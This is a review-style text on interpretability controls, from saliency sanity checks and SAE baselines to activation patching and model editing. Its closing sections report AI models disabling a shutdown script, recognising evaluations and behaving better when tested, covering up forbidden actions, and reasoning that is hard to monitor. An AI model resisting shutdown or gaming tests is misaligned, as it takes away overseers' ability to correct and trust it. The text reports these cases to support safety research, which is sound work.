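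The steering study did not adopt TCAV's repeated training runs. Each of its vectors came from a single pair of prompts, so the study can't show how much the result depends on the wording. When a vector is a difference of means, researchers can easily check this by recomputing it from different random halves of the examples and reporting how much the steering effect varies. It would also be useful to adapt TCAV's caption experiment by training a model to follow one of two cues, then testing whether steering along each cue's vector reveals which one the model follows.

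Steering has the advantage over TCAV that researchers can see its effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) follows up work in which researchers amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. But steering can also make the model worse at other tasks, so it needs tests that TCAV did not. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions. They did not test its effect on reasoning, where an error in one step can make the later steps wrong.

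## Tests of explanations and what the move to language changed

TCAV's comparison with random photographs is one of several tests of whether an explanation reflects what a network has learned. Image researchers had most of these tests by 2018, before interpretability research turned mainly to language models. Researchers applied some of them to language models almost immediately and others only years later. Researchers working on text also made new causal tests routine, and image researchers have since adopted them.

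### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers should change an explanation of that network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They started at the output of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and randomised one block of layers after another, redrawing the maps each time.

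Guided Backpropagation traces the class score back to the pixels but discards negative values at every ReLU. Its maps hardly changed, even when no trained weights remained. They look much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed as they should.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a more confusing result. Suppose four pixels have brightness 1, 1, 0 and 0. A trained network's gradient is (0.9, −0.5, 0.7, 0.2) and a random network's is (−0.6, 0.8, −0.4, 0.9). The products are (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the map shows only the size of each value, both networks seem to rely on the first two pixels, because the other two are black. In the real maps, the signs became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers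 were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

The choice of pictures affects the outcome of the test. If a picture shows one object on an empty background, a sensible map for almost any network will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures containing both a shape and a digit, with networks trained to name only one of the two. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the network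 in every setting.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later had a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

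Features in a random network may be easy to explain because the word "river" still enters as the same vector each time, and residual connections carry that vector upwards. An SAE can then find a feature for "river", and a judge can describe it accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained networks did contain more abstract features, but the usual score did not reflect this difference.

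More than six years separate the two studies, but *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the test to a language model in 2023. Features from its trained one-layer transformer scored clearly better than features from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in the smallest Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Researchers made the mistake of relying on the one-layer result for about 15 months while laboratories scaled SAEs up to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet.

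Researchers who trained probes on language models had a comparable control much sooner. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and checked whether a probe could learn these labels as well as it learned parts of speech. If it can, a high score on parts of speech may come from the probe's capacity to memorise.

### Random directions and deleted units

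Another test is whether a network's individual units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, which correspond to random directions in a layer's activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the pictures that most strongly activated single units and random directions in image networks. The pictures for a single unit seemed to share a theme, but so did the pictures for a random direction. They concluded that a layer's meaning lies in its whole activation space rather than in individual units.

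They judged the themes by eye, however, and people can find a theme in many small sets of pictures. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues used images in which people had outlined things such as lamps and trees, and counted how many units fired in the same places as one of these outlines. By this stricter measure, the network's own units produced far more matches than the directions obtained by randomly rotating the layer's axes, even though the rotation loses no information.

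Language researchers were slow to make this comparison. Bolukbasi's team made a similar one for BERT in 2021. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* included random directions among its baselines in 2023, ten years after Szegedy's paper. Tigges and colleagues made the comparison for neurons in a current language model in 2026.

Deleting units tests something else, namely whether a unit that is easy to describe also matters to the network. Morcos and colleagues examined this in 2018 in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured a unit's selectivity as

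(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation for the class that excites it most and r is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell. Selectivity hardly predicted the damage, so a tidy "cat neuron" could be no more important than a neuron nobody could describe.

This conclusion depends on averaging over classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and deleting one unit cuts accuracy on a single class from 80% to 30% without affecting the others. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A unit whose deletion lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points would rank as twice as important. Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues showed that deleting a single unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall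 accuracy.

Researchers used the same test on language within about a year. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues found two units in a recurrent language model, a design older than the transformer, that tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Deleting one of them made the model much worse at choosing the verb form when another noun came between the subject and the verb. Because they measured this one skill instead of average performance, they avoided the weakness in the image study. Tigges and colleagues similarly measured the effect of switching off a neuron in passages where it fires strongly.

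### Automatic judges in place of people

In the human studies of image models, people predicted which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Hase and Bansal ran comparable tests with people and text classifiers in 2020 and found that few kinds of explanation helped people predict. Later research on neurons and SAE features in language models mostly gave the prediction task to another language model.

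Using language models to write explanations made it possible to describe hundreds of thousands of units, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 XL. *Network Dissection* had already labelled image units automatically, but only with concepts that people had outlined in images beforehand. A language model can write descriptions without a preset list of concepts. Automatic scores also made it easy to compare SAEs and became part of benchmarks such as SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025.

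SAEBench scores descriptions of features with a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used for neurons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions,

(1/M) · Σ_m 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

where y_m is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, ŷ_m is the judge's prediction, and M is the number of passages. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the two agree. Such a score has to be read against the mix of passages. If a feature is active in 20% of them, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 0.8 without using the description.

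The choice of passages also affects correlation scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that scores dropped considerably when descriptions were scored on random passages alone, much as OpenAI's had. The SAE features still beat the baselines, especially in early layers.

An automatic judge can't show that a person would understand the unit from its description. It may also miss the same things as the model that wrote the description, particularly if one model does both, as in Heap and colleagues' study.

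### Matched prompts and activation patching

Activation patching tests causation directly. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. Vig and colleagues used the idea in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2, and a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues helped make it a standard tool.

Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". If someone changes the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Let d be the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The usual measure of a patch is

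(d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed).

Suppose d is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the changed one. If copying one head's output from the original run into the changed run raises d to 1.5, the measure is 4.5/6, or 75%. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads with several distinct functions.

The direction of the copying matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in a 2024 guide. Suppose two heads both carry the answer and either is enough. Copying one head's output from the original run into the changed run restores "Mary". Copying it from the changed run into the original has no effect, because the second head still supplies the answer. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss half of a circuit or fail to notice that it has a backup.

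Such pairs are easy to produce in text. Replacing one name leaves every other token unchanged, the sentence still reads normally, and the positions in the two runs line up. A template with a hundred names yields thousands of pairs. The model also outputs a score for each possible answer, so researchers can detect the change without training a classifier.

Removing a dog from a photograph is harder because something has to fill the space. A grey box or random noise makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the activations may change because of the filler and not because the dog is missing. The dog's outline also cuts across patches that contain grass or furniture. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the slow progress on models that handle both images and text to the lack of good ways to corrupt an image, and introduces NOTICE to provide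 one. Żukowska and colleagues had to remove objects with an image-editing model before they could search for circuits.

### Changing a stored association

Model editing moved from image models to language models. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and colleagues changed a rule inside an image-generating network, for example to make trees grow from the tops of towers. They treated a convolutional layer as a memory. A vector k represents a context, such as the top of a tower, and the weight matrix W maps it to Wk, which represents what to draw there.

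Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the idea to facts in GPT models two years later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first added noise to the vectors of a subject such as "The Space Needle" until the model lost the answer "Seattle". Then they restored individual activations to find out which ones brought the answer back. MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect. To change a fact, the researchers edited one of these layers. In its simplest form, the edit is

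W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

where k is now the set of neuron values for the subject and v is the output that would produce the new answer. For the edited subject, W′k is exactly v. For a vector at right angles to k, the output stays the same. But suppose k has length 1 and another subject's vector, also of length 1, has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it. That subject's output then moves by 0.3 times (v − Wk). The full method takes into account which vectors are common in ordinary text, to reduce such side effects. GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B had the same form.

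Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit, even though the successful edits had seemed to confirm that patching had found where the model stores its facts. This makes sense in a transformer, because many MLP layers can add a vector that favours a new answer, whether or not they supplied the old one. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change an answer, but not that the layer normally produces it.

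### Language tools applied to vision transformers

By 2024, researchers wanted to use the language methods on images. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* presented Prisma, a software library modelled on TransformerLens, which many people use to study language models. In one demonstration, Joseph changed a prediction from tabby cat to Border collie by replacing the output of a single attention head at the class token. The head was in a late layer, so the change passed through little else before reaching the classifier. Joseph left open whether the same head controls whether the model predicts a cat or a dog in other pictures.

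Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, partly blame missing software and pretrained models for the slow progress of interpretability research on image models. Their library covers more than 75 image and video models and includes more than 80 trained SAEs. The SAEs for a CLIP vision transformer had about 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small.

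Part of this difference may come from how the inputs are divided. The CLIP model splits an image into about 50 patches, so 500 features per patch gives about 25,000 active features per image. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once, which gives between 12,000 and 76,000 active features for a text of that length. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that each patch may contain more information than a token, or that training methods designed for text SAEs may work poorly on images.

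They also found layers where replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the model's loss, and they suspect that the SAE removes noise. Language researchers usually treat a small rise in loss as a sign that an SAE has captured what a layer does. By that standard, an SAE that lowers the loss scores better than an exact reconstruction would, even though it has changed the computation it was meant to describe.

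Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used Prisma to compare patching with probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. They drew their own pictures to avoid the problem of editing photographs. Each object was a black square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three, so they could remove an object cleanly by leaving its patches empty. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model until it counted up to ten objects without error, then patched activations between 20 pairs of pictures. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

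| Token and layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Poorly | Yes, as if the object had appeared or disappeared |
| Object, middle | Weakly | Yes, even when both pictures contained the object |
| Object, final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token, middle | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token, final | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising result came from the middle layers. One picture contained objects A and B, and a second was a copy without B. Copying A's middle-layer activation from the first picture into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was present in both. The token for A must therefore carry some information about the rest of the picture, but that information was imprecise. When the first picture had three objects, including a rectangle, and the second had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's activations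 raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

Some of the other results follow from the model's design. The classifier uses only the class token, so an object token can't affect the answer after the last attention layer, however clearly it encodes the count. The class token's behaviour in the middle layers is more informative. A probe could already read the count from the class token there, but replacing the token had no effect, probably because later layers were still adding information from the objects.

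The weak probe results for the middle layers may be due to a lack of data. Each token has 768 coordinates, and only 750 of the 1,000 pictures were for training. If the probes learned from only these examples, they could easily have missed a pattern that more data would reveal. The study still gives a clear example of information that is present in a network at a point where changing it has no effect, and anyone can repeat the test with drawn pictures.

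### Neglected controls and unfamiliar concepts

Some researchers think the language work repeated mistakes that others had already identified. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how a community close to AI safety grew up alongside the older one that studied language models within natural language processing. They distinguish several meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest meaning describes a claim about causes, but people also use the word simply to identify members of the newer community. The two groups had separate vocabularies and reading lists, so they could easily miss each other's results.

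The history of the randomisation test supports this criticism. Saliency researchers had shown in 2018 that a convincing explanation could come from the input alone, and probing researchers had their own control in 2019, but most SAE studies before 2025 reported scores without a random network for comparison. The move from images to language can't explain why SAE researchers rarely used such controls, because the probing controls were already available for language models. The criticism doesn't apply to ablation, which language researchers adopted quickly and in some ways improved.

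Supporters of the move to language can point to patching. Image researchers could delete units, but they had no easy way to change one fact about an input while holding everything else constant. The other main argument is safety, since the capabilities of language models were growing fastest. A commenter on Joseph's post objected to calling work on images crucial when interpretability methods had not yet solved a useful problem in any kind of model. The commenter thought the main obstacle was showing that the methods work at all, and that extending them to new kinds of data would not help much with that.

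Another commenter replied that images might reveal problems that are hidden in text. Researchers already have words for grammar, people and places, so they look for circuits that match those words. Wang and colleagues could study how GPT-2 finds an indirect object because "indirect object" is already a term in grammar. A model may also use categories that have no name in any human language, and researchers may dismiss these as noise or force them into the nearest familiar description.

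InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are a good example because the contrast they detect had no existing name. Automatic descriptions could make such discoveries less likely in language models, since a feature that is hard to put into words gets a low score. The same commenter added that image models are small for what they can do, and that researchers can render a 3D scene and know exactly what the right output is.

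Images don't remove this risk by themselves. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are also a human vocabulary, and Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird". People also overestimate how well they understand pictures, as they did with DINOv2's features. Images are most useful as a check when researchers can vary a stimulus without naming it, as they did with the angle and curvature of drawn lines.

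### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The largest laboratories have moved towards more practical tests. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and measured progress by how accurately a sparse dictionary could reconstruct activations. Smith and colleagues call this a tactical error in the December 2025 post announcing the team's new direction, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. They still value SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

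The team now tries simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to analyze its activations.

Their main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

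Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its main long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable components and explain how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. It wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent cases of such behaviour include cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

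Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but for one of the reasons Lindsey gives, this will work less often if more of the reasoning takes place internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Goodfire has chosen a different approach, with Cammarata calling for researchers to study a network's own neurons directly.

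Practical work still depends on the older controls. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true. When the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, and they checked these findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

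The benchmark has a known answer, as did the test in which Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures. Adebayo's question also applies here, because a capable language model can write a plausible description from very little information. A simple control would be to give the model an activation from an unrelated text and check that the description changes to match.
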